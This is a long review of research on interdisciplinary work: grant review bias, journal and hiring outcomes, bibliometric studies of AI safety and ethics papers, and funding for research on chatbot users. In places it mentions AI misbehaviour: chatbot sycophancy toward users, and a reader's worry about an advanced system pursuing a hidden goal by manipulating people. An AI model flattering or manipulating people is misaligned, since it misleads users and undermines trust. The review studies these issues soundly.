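A reviewer may understand a proposal and still dislike it because it departs from how their own field does things. Oxley found a tendency towards *cognitive particularism*, a preference for research that resembles one's own, in individual panellists' assessments. Discussion and the funder's procedures may reinforce this tendency. Oxley presents the study as exploratory, and it can't be used to estimate how many proposals miss out on funding this way.

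The panellists Lamont and colleagues interviewed described nearly the opposite. Most believed that people were hardest on proposals from their own field, partly because they knew enough to find the weaknesses. One chair said that the more Middle East specialists a panel had, the fewer Middle East proposals got through. But one panellist checked his scores, found that he had marked down anthropology and history, and told the panel. Colleagues described two philosophers as eager for a philosophy proposal to win, while a historian admitted that he could be strict with history proposals because they won so often.

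People may misremember how they behaved, or present themselves as more impartial than they were, so an experiment is more convincing. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues worked with an American medical school to change how it awarded early funding for research on endocrine disease. The school received 150 short proposals, each by a single author, and recruited 142 of its researchers as reviewers. Roughly equal numbers of reviewers had published on the disease, had only written papers with someone who had, or had no link to it.

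Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals for likely impact on a scale of 1 to 10. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals and didn't discuss them with one another. Because the assignment was random, differences in proposal quality can't explain why close and distant reviewers scored differently.

Reviewers from outside the disease area gave scores 0.37 points higher on average. Boudreau and colleagues also compared the keywords of each proposal with those of the reviewer's own publications. On this finer measure, the most distant reviewers scored proposals about one point higher than the closest ones. The standard deviation of all scores was 2.6. The choice of reviewers could easily decide who won, since the average proposal would have moved by more than 30 places out of 150 if only the closest experts had ranked them.

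Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists were harsher because they noticed more. A treatment's possible benefits are easy to appreciate, but a flaw in the method may be visible only to someone who has used it. Boudreau and colleagues also considered whether reviewers were protecting their own interests, but the pattern of scores did not fit that explanation.

The result implies that when a funder sends each proposal to specialists, mixed proposals should score slightly higher than single-field ones, because they are further from their reviewers. The measure of closeness is based on the angle between two lists of keywords. A reviewer who works only on machine learning has a similarity of 1 to a pure machine learning proposal, but 1/√2, or 0.71, to one split evenly between machine learning and psychology. A psychologist would be equally far from the mixed proposal. Distance from the reviewer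 therefore can't by itself explain the Australian funding gap.

Novelty might lower the scores of proposals that cross fields. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the biomedical literature. On a straight-line estimate, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. But scores rose with novelty at low levels, and nearly all the loss fell on the most novel fifth. Proposals that combine distant fields are likely to be in that fifth, because their keywords have seldom appeared together.

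This part of the experiment is weaker evidence because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal. Boudreau and colleagues controlled for the topic, the proposal's length and the author's publications and citations, which left them with 689 of the 2,130 scores. They could not rule out that highly novel projects are less likely to succeed, in which case the reviewers were right to mark them down.

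A reviewer can be particularistic in Oxley's sense and still judge work on their own subject harshly. A psychologist who studies flattery might prefer experiments to interviews on any topic, yet find more faults in an experiment on flattery than in one on memory. The medical experiment measured closeness of subject among people with broadly similar training, so it would not have detected a dispute over what counts as good evidence. Such a dispute is more likely when a computer scientist and a psychologist read the same proposal.

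### What happens in the panel

*Understanding conservatism in grant peer review* (Oxley, 2025) draws on observations of 75 panels and interviews with 82 panellists over three years, at five national, Nordic and European funders. Panellists paid more attention to a proposal's faults than to its potential, and preferred safe outcomes to uncertain ones. Discussion tended to strengthen both habits, as did scoring guides that reserved the top mark for a proposal without faults. When few proposals could win, panellists came to see their job as rejecting applications, and looked for reasons to do so.

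These habits could hurt a mixed proposal more than a narrow one. Suppose each specialist finds the most faults in the part they know best, as in the medical experiment, and the panel defers to them, as in the American fellowship competitions. The strictest psychologist would then judge the psychology in a proposal on sycophancy, and the strictest engineer would judge its machine learning, while a narrow proposal would face severe judgement in only one field. Without discussion, an engineer's milder view of the psychology would help offset the psychologist's harsh one. None of these studies tested this combination, but it would explain how panels could penalise mixed work even though reviewers are gentler with subjects they don't know.

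Disciplinary panels might make matters worse by having no member from one of the fields. The European networks programme gave only weak evidence on this. Journals offer a better comparison, because the same publisher may run both single-discipline and multidisciplinary journals.

### What journals accept

*Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) analysed 128,950 papers submitted to 62 Institute of Physics Publishing journals between 2018 and 2022, including rejected papers. Most earlier studies of papers, like most studies of grants, covered only successful submissions.

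Xiang and colleagues gave each paper two scores from 0 to 1. The first measures how widely the paper's *topic* spreads across fields, judged from its title and abstract, and the second measures how widely its *knowledge base* spreads, judged from the works it cites. Both work much like the Australian distance score.

A paper was 1.2 percentage points less likely to be accepted if its topic was one standard deviation more interdisciplinary, but 0.9 points more likely if its references were. Individual reviews moved in the same directions, by 0.4 and 0.7 points. Papers with more interdisciplinary topics also tend to have more interdisciplinary references (correlation 0.56), so the two effects partly offset each other when measured separately. When Xiang and colleagues put both scores into one regression, the coefficient for topic grew by about 70% and the one for references more than doubled.

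Their published coefficients also show how the two scores combine. The table compares the odds of acceptance for each combination with those of a paper that is average on both scores. "Wide" means one standard deviation above the average and "narrow" means one below.

| Topic | References | Odds of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Wide | +17% |
| Wide | Wide | +5% |
| Narrow | Narrow | +4% |
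| Wide | Average | −9% |
| Wide | Narrow | −21% |

About 54% of the papers in the sample were accepted, so the top and bottom rows correspond to acceptance rates of roughly 57% and 48%. Xiang and colleagues conclude that papers with wide topics face no penalty when their references are also wide. Such papers do slightly better than average, but a narrow topic with equally wide references would do better still. On these coefficients, the penalty for a wide topic disappears only when the references are about 2.3 standard deviations wider than average, which is rare.

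References may matter so much because a broad question needs a broad body of knowledge, and papers without one are worse. Or editors may send broad papers to reviewers from several disciplines, each of whom expects to see their own field cited. Hindi (2025), in *Does interdisciplinarity pay off*, quotes Teplitskiy's suggestion that the result for topics may arise because several audiences are hard to please at once. Either way, a paper that made claims about users' feelings but cited only machine learning research would be at a disadvantage.

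The direction of these effects depended on the type of journal. The publisher labels 10 of the 62 journals interdisciplinary and lists another 18 under more than one subject. Wide topics and wide references were both associated with higher acceptance at these 28 journals and lower acceptance at the other 34, although reviewers at the 34 still favored wide references. Xiang and colleagues' advice to cite widely whatever the journal therefore fits reviewers' recommendations better than it fits the final decisions at single-discipline journals.

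This is the best available evidence that disciplinary organisation matters, but authors choose where to submit. Those with strong interdisciplinary papers may choose interdisciplinary journals, and those who send such papers to a pure physics journal may have misjudged its readers. A fair test would require submitting the same papers to both kinds of journal.

Xiang and colleagues call the effects surprisingly small, and for most authors they are. But reporting them per standard deviation makes them look smaller than the Australian gap, which compares opposite ends of the scale. The topic scale spans about 4.7 standard deviations, and over that whole range their estimate would cut the odds of acceptance by about 23%, compared with a third for Australian grants. The true figure for journals could be higher, because the analysis covers only those of the 224,259 submissions that Xiang and colleagues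 could match to a public database. It would miss a broad paper that no journal accepted and whose authors never posted it online.

The journals also publish mostly physical science, so few of their papers combine it with social science. A paper joining physics to materials science is easier to review than one joining machine learning to psychology. The findings apply to AI safety mainly as a warning that "interdisciplinary" can describe a paper's question or its sources, and that interdisciplinary questions and interdisciplinary sources may have opposite effects.

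### The time it takes to build a shared language

Single-cell analysis, which studies cells one at a time, depends on both laboratory biologists and people who write software. *Challenges and emerging directions in single-cell analysis*, a paper by practitioners, calls the lack of a common language "a significant problem in almost every new project". It adds that interdisciplinary work tends to be slower, which is a disadvantage when funders want quick results, and that disciplines differ in how they publish, whom they hire and at what age.

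Leahey, Beckman and Stanko report in *Prominent but Less Productive* (2015) that scientists who did more interdisciplinary work produced fewer papers but received more citations. *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding* (2021), the British comparison of matched investigators, suggests that the time needed to build relationships and a common language may hold down productivity.

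Slow or hostile reviewing would also reduce output, so a count of papers can't identify the cause. None of these studies measured how long team members took to understand one another. Of the four explanations, this one is the most widely accepted among people who do the work, but it has the least direct evidence.

### Hiring, promotion and staying in research

Unlike a grant panel, which judges a project once, a university judges a researcher repeatedly, using measures such as papers and citations that may reward specialists sooner. In a survey for a 2004 report, described by Klein (2017), provosts, the senior academic officers of American universities, ranked promotion first among five major obstacles to interdisciplinary research on their campuses. According to a later report, most universities lacked explicit criteria for judging collaborative work. The ranking is the opinion of people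 who know how promotion works, but it does not measure how many researchers missed promotion.

The data on hiring are better. In *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (2025), Zheng, Peng and colleagues followed 32,977 people who earned doctorates between 2005 and 2018 and then got tenure-track posts at 355 American universities. They scored each person from 0 to 1 by the spread of references in the papers they published around the time of their doctorate, then checked who started at a university in the top 5% for their subject.

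In four of five broad fields, a score 0.1 higher was associated with 10.5 to 13.1% lower odds of such a post. This held after adjusting for the rank of the university that awarded the doctorate, the person's publications and citations, and the supervisor's seniority and output. The absolute differences were small. For a post in one's original field at a top-10% university, a score 0.1 higher was associated with a probability 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points lower.

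Mathematics and computing, the field closest to much AI safety research, was the exception, with no clear overall penalty. But highly interdisciplinary graduates in this field were less likely to get top posts if they came from top universities or stayed in their original field. Those who moved into a different field faced little or no disadvantage. If the pattern holds for individuals, a computer scientist who studied flattery with psychologists might do better applying to an information school than to a traditional computer science department.

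Zheng and colleagues suspect that departments hire people who resemble their existing staff. At the highest-ranked universities, existing staff were less interdisciplinary, and newly hired specialists did research closer to that of their colleagues. Women's doctoral work was more interdisciplinary than men's on average (0.45 against 0.41), so this preference would disadvantage women slightly more.

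The data can't confirm that hiring committees caused this, because they cover only people who got jobs, not their applications. Interdisciplinary graduates may have applied to fewer top departments or preferred others. As with the British grants, later results partly test whether interdisciplinary candidates faced a higher bar, and here they offer some support. In biology and health, a doctoral score 0.1 higher went with 0.74 more publications ten years after the doctorate at top-10% universities, against 0.28 elsewhere. But the more interdisciplinary hires had about the same citation impact as their colleagues, and fields whose papers cite a wide range of work may publish more anyway.

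*Slow convergence* (Berkes, Marion and colleagues, 2024) tracked 154,021 people in a database who received biomedical doctorates in the United States or elsewhere between 1970 and 2013, including those who never got a university post. It counted a research career as over after five years without a paper. Half of the 1% whose early work was most interdisciplinary had stopped publishing after about eight years, while it took more than 20 years for half of the moderately interdisciplinary researchers to stop.

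Weak papers don't seem to be the reason. Papers that cited only their own discipline were the most likely to fall in the bottom quarter for citations, and the more interdisciplinary a paper was, the less likely it was to fall there. But citations accumulate slowly, and a young researcher may need a job before they do.

The eight-year figure describes only the most interdisciplinary researchers, about 1,500 people, so it is weak evidence about someone who works with one neighbouring field. Leaving publishing is also not always a failure, since a biologist who learns to program may leave for a well-paid job in industry. Berkes and colleagues also took publication histories from PubMed, a biomedical database, so researchers who began to publish in computer science journals might appear to have stopped, and the most interdisciplinary researchers are the most likely to make that move.

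Those who stayed tended to become more specialised over time, and new graduates were less interdisciplinary than working researchers. Biomedical research still grew more interdisciplinary, because people who began as specialists broadened later. Some funders support this later broadening. The National Academies' *Outcomes and Impacts of Convergence* describes a Mellon Foundation fellowship whose applicants already had tenure in one field and wanted to pursue another. Crossing fields after tenure is safer, but work on a problem that depends on such people has to wait until they have tenure.

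Early-career researchers don't always see bias as their main difficulty. In *Navigating interdisciplinary coastal research in the UK*, they ranked finding a suitable journal and the lack of recognition for interdisciplinary work among the least common barriers. Heavy workloads, a shortage of jobs and a lack of suitable funding had each affected half of them, and 45% had struggled with short-term contracts. Specialists face these problems too, but an interdisciplinary researcher on a two-year contract may spend much of it learning a second field.

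### Where the designs disagree

Leahey, Beckman and Stanko found that interdisciplinary scientists published less, while Zheng and colleagues found that they published more. Selection could explain much of the difference. Zheng and colleagues looked only at people who had won tenure-track posts, and if many interdisciplinary researchers leave research early, those who remain may be the most productive. The British investigators whom *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding* describes as "late bloomers" had also stayed in research long enough to succeed.

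Career records show where tens of thousands of people ended up over decades, but they rarely show why, because people choose both how widely to work and where to apply. Interviews and observation can help explain decisions. For example, they can reveal that a panel deferred to its one specialist on Russia, which no database records. But they can't show how much such deference changes the share of interdisciplinary proposals that win.

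The evidence on novelty also conflicts. The most novel medical proposals scored badly, but Xiang and colleagues cite research in which journals rated more novel papers higher. They also cite a correlation of 0.89 between a common measure of novelty and a common measure of interdisciplinarity, both based on references, so the conflict matters for interdisciplinary work in general. The most likely explanation is that reviewers who doubt that two methods will work together can check the results in a finished paper, but have to guess when they read a proposal. If so, interdisciplinary research is judged most harshly at the proposal stage, and fair treatment by journals can't help projects that never got funded.

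The medical experiment gives the firmest evidence of cause, because only it controlled which reviewers judged which proposals, but it addressed a narrow question. It showed that reviewers are stricter when a proposal is closer to their own subject, in one disease area at one university, and did not compare mixed proposals with single-field ones. An experiment could make that comparison by randomly assigning specialists from two fields to both kinds of proposal and recording their scores before and after discussion. The first scores would show whether individual reviewers penalise mixed work, and any change would show the effect of the panel's discussion.

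## What publication records show about AI safety research across disciplines

The leading AI conferences accepted almost no safety papers in 2020, but by 2025 about one in sixteen of their accepted papers was on safety. Academics no longer ignore the subject as a whole, but it is less clear whether the growth has extended to problems that need several disciplines.

Four recent studies address this question using *bibliometrics*, the study of research through data on publications, authors and citations. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) measures how much safety research the conferences accept and what evidence it uses. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) looks at who writes papers with whom. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines whether papers on safety discuss the concerns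 of ethics research, and vice versa. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) examines the disciplines of the people who write about AI and society.

| Study | Papers | Period | Method of sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 accepted by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics | 2020–2025 | Language models read titles and abstracts |
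| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 on safety or ethics, out of 102,329 at twelve conferences | 2020–2025 | Keyword search, then a language model |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 1,775 from two ethics conferences and 1,780 on safety from many sources | Up to July 2025 | A language model read full texts |
| Markus and colleagues | 101,919 posted on arXiv, a site for sharing papers, often before peer review | 2014–2024 | A classifier trained on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences |

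Three of the studies compare AI safety with AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody is accountable for. AI ethics draws more on law and the social sciences than AI safety does, so the distance between the two fields gives some idea of the distance between disciplines, but only a rough one because both fields include people from several disciplines.

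### How fast safety research grew

Silva and Oduro used a language model to assign each paper to one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. A second pass removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a minor topic. They defined safety narrowly, as research on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control.

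By this definition, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. The conferences nearly tripled in size, so the share of accepted papers is a better measure. Safety's share rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, while the share of ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%. Safety overtook ethics in 2025.

Some of the growth comes from the rules for sorting papers. Silva and Oduro classify research on tricking a narrow image-recognition model as reliability research, but research on tricking a chatbot as safety research. A researcher who attacked image models in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would therefore have entered the safety count without changing specialty. This can't explain most of the thirteenfold rise in share, but it means some new safety papers don't reflect a new interest in safety.

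The size of the field depends even more on which papers count as safety research. Silva and Oduro found 4,317 papers that Roytburg and Miller had also classified. The two teams mostly agreed about ethics, but only 27% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety met Silva and Oduro's narrower definition. Silva and Oduro classified another 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. Researchers disagree about whether making a model more robust is safety work, so neither study is wrong.

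A second language model's labels agreed with the first's on 98% of papers about whether to keep them as safety or ethics. The labels agreed less on whether the concern was central to a paper, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The growth appears both before and after the second pass, so the trend is much more reliable than any single count.

Silva and Oduro also report that 97.1% of safety papers appeared at machine learning and language processing conferences, and only 63 at the three ethics conferences. The low count reflects the small size of the ethics conferences, which published just 2.5% of all the papers, rather than avoidance. Safety made up 3.7% of the papers they accepted, compared with 3.1% elsewhere. Ethics research is notably concentrated, with about a third of it at those three conferences.

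### How much of it concerns products and their users

Hardly any of these safety papers study people. Silva and Oduro recorded the kinds of method and evidence each abstract described, and one paper could have several kinds.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Human studies | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
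| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The safety column amounts to about 24 studies of people in six years, and fewer than 20 papers that drew on a deployed system. Both numbers are low partly because Silva and Oduro generally class research on harm to people as ethics. Even when safety and ethics are combined, which removes that problem, only about 7% of the 6,408 papers studied people and 3% used evidence from deployed systems.

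The boundary between AI safety and AI ethics also divides research on sycophancy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list sycophancy as a safety risk and emotional over-reliance on AI as an ethics risk. Under that classification, measuring how often a chatbot flatters people would be safety research, while studying what happens to those people would be ethics research.

Silva and Oduro mainly argue that safety research ignores harm to Black people, and none of the 2,182 safety abstracts named Black communities. Some papers in their corpus found that toxicity filters and alignment training, both meant to make language models less harmful, had harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These papers were presented as ethics research, so an engineer who followed only the safety literature could easily miss them.

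About 11% of AI safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, and that share barely changed between 2020–2022 and 2023–2025. The number of such papers still rose from about 17 to about 229 because the field grew so quickly, but harm to people continued to receive less attention than the models themselves.

Catastrophic risks, like user-facing problems, are the subject of few papers. Dangerous-capability tests, scheming and deception, biological risk and methods for controlling untrusted AI together account for just 28 safety papers, although such risks are central to the public case for AI safety. The count must be low partly because safety researchers often publish through preprints and blog posts, which a conference count leaves out.

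The same limitation affects research on users. Neither corpus includes any psychology conferences or CHI, the main HCI conference. Both also leave out journals, so they would miss a study like the *Science* experiments on flattering chatbots. The 1% figure shows what machine learning conferences accept as safety research, but it is much weaker evidence of how many researchers anywhere are studying chatbot users.

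Companies hold the records of what users do, so they might do more of this work than academics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that safety and reliability made up 16% of corporate AI papers and 12% of academic ones, after adjusting for how much each side contributed to joint papers. The difference is modest, and the figures include all kinds of safety research. Companies may also study their users without publishing the results.

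### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller report that over 80% of collaborations are within either AI safety or AI ethics. They searched conference papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. They scored each paper by the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list. They labeled papers at either extreme "pure" safety or "pure" ethics, and the rest "mixed".

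They scored authors in the same way, by combining the scores of their papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, they linked each pair who had written together. The headline figure, 83.1%, is the share of these links that join two people from the same field.

It is probably weaker evidence of separation than it seems. Let *a* be the number of links between safety authors, *b* the number between ethics authors and *c* the number that cross. Roytburg and Miller also give a figure for each field:

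*a* / (*a* + *c*) = 0.735 and *b* / (*b* + *c*) = 0.682

These imply that *b* = 0.773*a* and *c* = 0.361*a*, so

(*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*) = 1.773 / 2.134 = 0.831

This matches the headline figure exactly, which suggests that everyone in the calculation belonged to one of two groups. But 51% of the authors were mixed. If Roytburg and Miller had left them out, *c* would be zero, because a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never share a paper. They seem to have assigned mixed authors to one side or the other. If so, the 83% includes collaborations between people who have each worked on both subjects.

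With two groups of this size, random pairing would put about 51% of links inside a group, so 83% is still well above chance. But some of the difference is automatic, because authors get their labels from their papers and co-authors share papers. Two people who only ever write together will always have the same label, whatever their attitude to the other field. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, which breaks this connection and makes the real network look more divided than the shuffled ones.

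They also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors from safety to ethics. The figure was 52.9% in the shuffled networks, so most of this dependence is not specific to the two fields, since most co-authorship networks depend on a few prolific people.

Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks, which supports some separation between the two fields. But chains of up to five links connected only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so an ethics author was slightly easier to reach from safety than from elsewhere in ethics.

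The evidence therefore points to a real but moderate divide. It can't show whether the divide is growing, because Roytburg and Miller put all six years into one network. In *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), Andrus, Dean and colleagues had already described AI safety, fairness research and work on robots that interact with people as siloed. They traced this to the groups' different worries, which were extinction, inequality and accidents respectively.

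Co-authorship data can't show whether people who never write together still read each other's work. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) cites Roytburg and Miller as having found that each field mostly cites itself, but Roytburg and Miller deliberately did not study citations. The paper uses this supposed finding to recommend that conferences recruit separate reviewers for different kinds of alignment research. Specialised papers might get better reviews that way, but a paper that combined two kinds could face the same difficulty as an interdisciplinary proposal before a single-discipline grant panel.

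### Whether the two fields discuss each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh analyzed the text of papers instead of their authors. They took ethics papers from the two largest AI ethics conferences. Safety has no comparable conference, so they started with the papers collected for *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed work, and added papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Their study therefore includes preprints, unlike the conference studies.

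A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. *Engagement* measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, and *integration* measures how far it brings the two fields' ideas together. Scores of 3 or 4 count as high, and papers fall into four types depending on whether they score high or low on each scale.

| Type | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
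| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on the internal circuits of a language model may have no reason to mention ethics. The scores also measure contact between two fields rather than between disciplines. A psychologist and an engineer could design an experiment on flattery together, and their paper could still be classed as disengaged because it never mentions AI ethics.

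Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing, though only 1.5% did so. Safety papers were somewhat more likely to bridge the two fields (2.1% against 1.2%). Bridging papers clustered around whose values an AI system should follow, and about a quarter dealt with reward modelling. None dealt with making models robust to attack, whereas 20% of the disengaged papers did.

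This is encouraging for work on sycophancy, because reward modelling involves both its technical and human sides. But 59 papers is a small sample, and their scores are uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the language model was only moderate (kappa 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the higher figures don't reflect independent judgments.

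### Computer scientists writing about society

Only Markus and colleagues tracked authors' disciplines over time. They looked up each author's other publications and assigned the author to computer science and engineering, natural science and medicine, or social science and the humanities. Authors with at least 90% of their publications in one category got a single label, and all others got two.

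They then measured the share of sentences in each paper that were "societal", meaning that the sentence mentioned an ethical value such as fairness or a public issue such as misinformation. The share averaged 20.9% in papers by teams with a social scientist or humanities scholar but no natural scientist, compared with 7.8% in papers by computer scientists alone. The main research question was societal in 35% of the first group of papers and 8% of the second.

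Yet teams made up only of computer scientists now write most of the societal content. Their share of all societal sentences rose from 49.0% in 2014 to 71.2% in 2024, while the share from teams that included social scientists fell from 25.7% to 3.8%. Computer scientists' teams were a stable majority of all teams over this period, so their growing share of societal sentences reflects a change in what they write about.

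Teams with social scientists may have produced more societal writing in 2024 than in 2014, even though their share of it fell. This would be true if the total grew more than 6.8-fold over the decade, which is plausible in a field that expanded this quickly. Computer scientists may have added to this work without replacing any of it.

"Societal" is also much broader than safety. A sentence qualifies if it mentions using political tweets as data, and medical imaging is one of the most common societal topics. A computer scientist who trains a model to read X-rays may not need help from a social scientist, while someone studying whether chatbots make lonely people lonelier probably does, but both projects count equally toward the overall trend.

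The labels may also miss some social science. HCI researchers publish largely in computing, so a team of them could interview chatbot users and still count as computer-science-only. Markus and colleagues suggest that computational social science, which applies computing to social questions, may explain part of the trend for the same reason. With thresholds below 90%, they still found that mixed teams wrote more about society, but that check covers only the difference between teams, not the change over time.

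References are another measure of breadth. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) calculated how evenly AI papers' references are spread across disciplines and found mostly stable values, which suggests that AI researchers have not narrowed their reading. However, a fifth of the literature cited in AI and machine learning comes from engineering fields such as control systems, and a paper can score as broad on this measure without citing any social science.

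Together, the four studies give good evidence that attention to safety has grown, but not that collaboration across disciplines has grown with it. Only Markus and colleagues followed teams over time, and they covered AI and society in general. A direct test would track the disciplines of the people who write safety papers each year, including papers in the journals and HCI conferences where much of the research on users appears.

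### Two ideas of alignment

In a May 2024 post on a statistics blog, computer scientist Jessica Hullman discussed why machine learning and human-computer interaction (HCI) researchers might work apart even if they had the same goal. Both groups want technology to fit human values and needs, which machine learning researchers call *alignment*, but they disagree about where the work starts.

In machine learning, alignment usually starts with a model and a way to collect people's preferences, as in RLHF. This raises questions about people, such as how many comparisons someone can make before getting careless. Hullman thinks machine learning researchers can often answer these themselves, and that psychophysics, the study of how people perceive and judge stimuli, may be more useful to them than HCI.

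HCI researchers start by finding out what different groups of people need, and are prepared to discover that the project has the wrong aim. Hullman compares them to a statistician who is asked for a better technique and replies that the client has collected the wrong data. She also describes software for experts who track disease outbreaks. Its designers expected to display statistical uncertainty, but the experts were more concerned that some places reported worse data than others, which they knew from experience but could not see in the numbers.

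The machine learning approach to sycophancy would be to collect better ratings of flattering and honest answers. An HCI researcher might ask whether a rating given seconds after reading an answer can ever measure whether the answer helps a person who is fighting with his brother. If it can't, better ratings won't solve the problem, and the developer may need to study users for weeks.

One reader of the post objected that alignment researchers mostly worry about other failures, such as an advanced system that pursues a hidden goal and manipulates people to achieve it. The reader did not see how a better interface would help. Hullman replied that HCI covers much more than interfaces, but agreed that it would not solve many of the specific problems that machine learning researchers call alignment. The case for collaboration is therefore strongest where the harm depends on how people use a system.

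Even there, Hullman sees little incentive for the average machine learning researcher to adopt HCI methods. Collaboration between the two fields is likely to be slow and messy, and machine learning moves quickly. She thinks it is up to HCI researchers to learn machine learning well enough to make concrete suggestions and publish at its conferences. This is one experienced researcher's opinion, but it fits the small number of human studies that Silva and Oduro found.

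The effects of her advice would also be hard to see in the publication data. An HCI researcher who followed it would bring knowledge of users into machine learning, but Markus and colleagues' method would probably count that researcher as a computer scientist.

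## Who pays for research on how AI products affect their users

Several funders explicitly invite applications to study how chatbots affect their users, but the larger programmes are meant mainly for research on the systems themselves. The companies that make the chatbots have the best data on users and can run experiments that no university could.

### What funders offered in 2025 and 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025, has run three grant programmes. One of them, the systemic safety grants, dealt with risks that come from how society uses AI. *Systemic Safety Grants* invited applicants "in every field", and AISI's suggested questions included how much reliance on AI is acceptable. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, 20 projects won grants. Three are about workers, including one on how automation affects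 operators' skills, but no project title mentions flattery, companionship or personal advice.

The Challenge Fund, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in March 2025, is a better fit for research on sycophancy. *Navigating the uncharted* lists emotional dependence on AI as one of four priorities that AISI's Societal Resilience team is working on and funding through the fund. The team also runs experiments on how people use AI, with methods partly from the social sciences.

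The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its third and largest programme, the Alignment Project, with other governments, philanthropies and companies. The project's two goals for applicants, set out in AISI's *Our priority research areas*, are to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security and to design systems that don't attempt such actions. A study of why chatbots flatter people might qualify if it helped to explain misaligned behaviour in general, but a study of how flattery affects a marriage probably wouldn't.

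Among philanthropies, Schmidt Sciences comes closest to naming the problem. In *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), it cites sycophancy as a form of misalignment already present in deployed systems, and asks when models reinforce "manipulative, misleading, or approval-seeking dynamics" in long interactions with real users. It also asks for evaluations with construct validity, a long-standing concern in psychology that a test should measure what it claims to measure. But the programme supports technical research, and assessors look for technical expertise in the team. It excludes policy work and near-term product engineering, so a team that found a harmful design might have to look elsewhere for money to fix it.

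Schmidt Sciences also runs a programme for the humanities and AI, and describes the ideal project as one led jointly by people from both fields. Funders rarely ask for interdisciplinary leadership. However, the programme suits a philosopher of friendship better than an experimental psychologist.

The table compares these five programmes. The totals aren't annual budgets, and the Challenge Fund figure comes from *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*, an article in the trade magazine SC Magazine UK.

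| Programme | Total | Per grant | Who may lead a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic safety grants (announced 2024) | Up to £8.5m | Up to £200,000 | Universities, companies and non-profits |
| Challenge Fund (2025) | £5m | £50,000–£200,000 | Universities and non-profits |
| Alignment Project (2025) | £27m | £50,000–£1m | Universities, companies and non-profits |
| Schmidt, trustworthy AI (2026) | No total in the call | Up to $1m, or $1m to over $5m | Universities and non-profits |
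| Schmidt, humanities and AI (2026) | 15–25 awards | $100,000–$800,000 | Universities and non-profits |

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropy formerly called Open Philanthropy, has separate funding calls on catastrophic risk and on human wellbeing. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical safety research starts from the danger that AI systems might pursue goals nobody intended. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, open to individuals and organisations worldwide until January 2026, excluded work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks".

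A third call, which closed in August 2026, offered $10–30 million for work on AI and human health and wellbeing. It focused particularly on people in low- and middle-income countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). The money also had to cover policy, implementation and building the field, so only part of it could go to research on chatbot users.

These priorities are a different obstacle from the ones that grant panels create. A funder who thinks advanced AI could kill millions of people has a reason to pay for research on that danger first, even without any prejudice against psychology. Fairer reviewing wouldn't help a sycophancy proposal that the funder had ruled out of scope.

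American social scientists also face less secure public funding. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation, which helped to fund the *Science* study of sycophancy, began cancelling grants that it judged no longer fitted its priorities, including grants on misinformation. Research on how chatbots change people's opinions is closely related to misinformation research. The cancellations don't show how much money for research on chatbot users was lost, but they give applicants a reason to avoid the topic.

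### What the sums show

By its own figures, AISI has put far less money into research on society than into research on AI systems. Its 20 systemic safety grants came to at most £4 million. Adding the whole Challenge Fund makes £9 million, a third of the Alignment Project's funding. The real gap is probably larger, because the Challenge Fund also covers subjects such as misuse and human oversight of autonomous systems.

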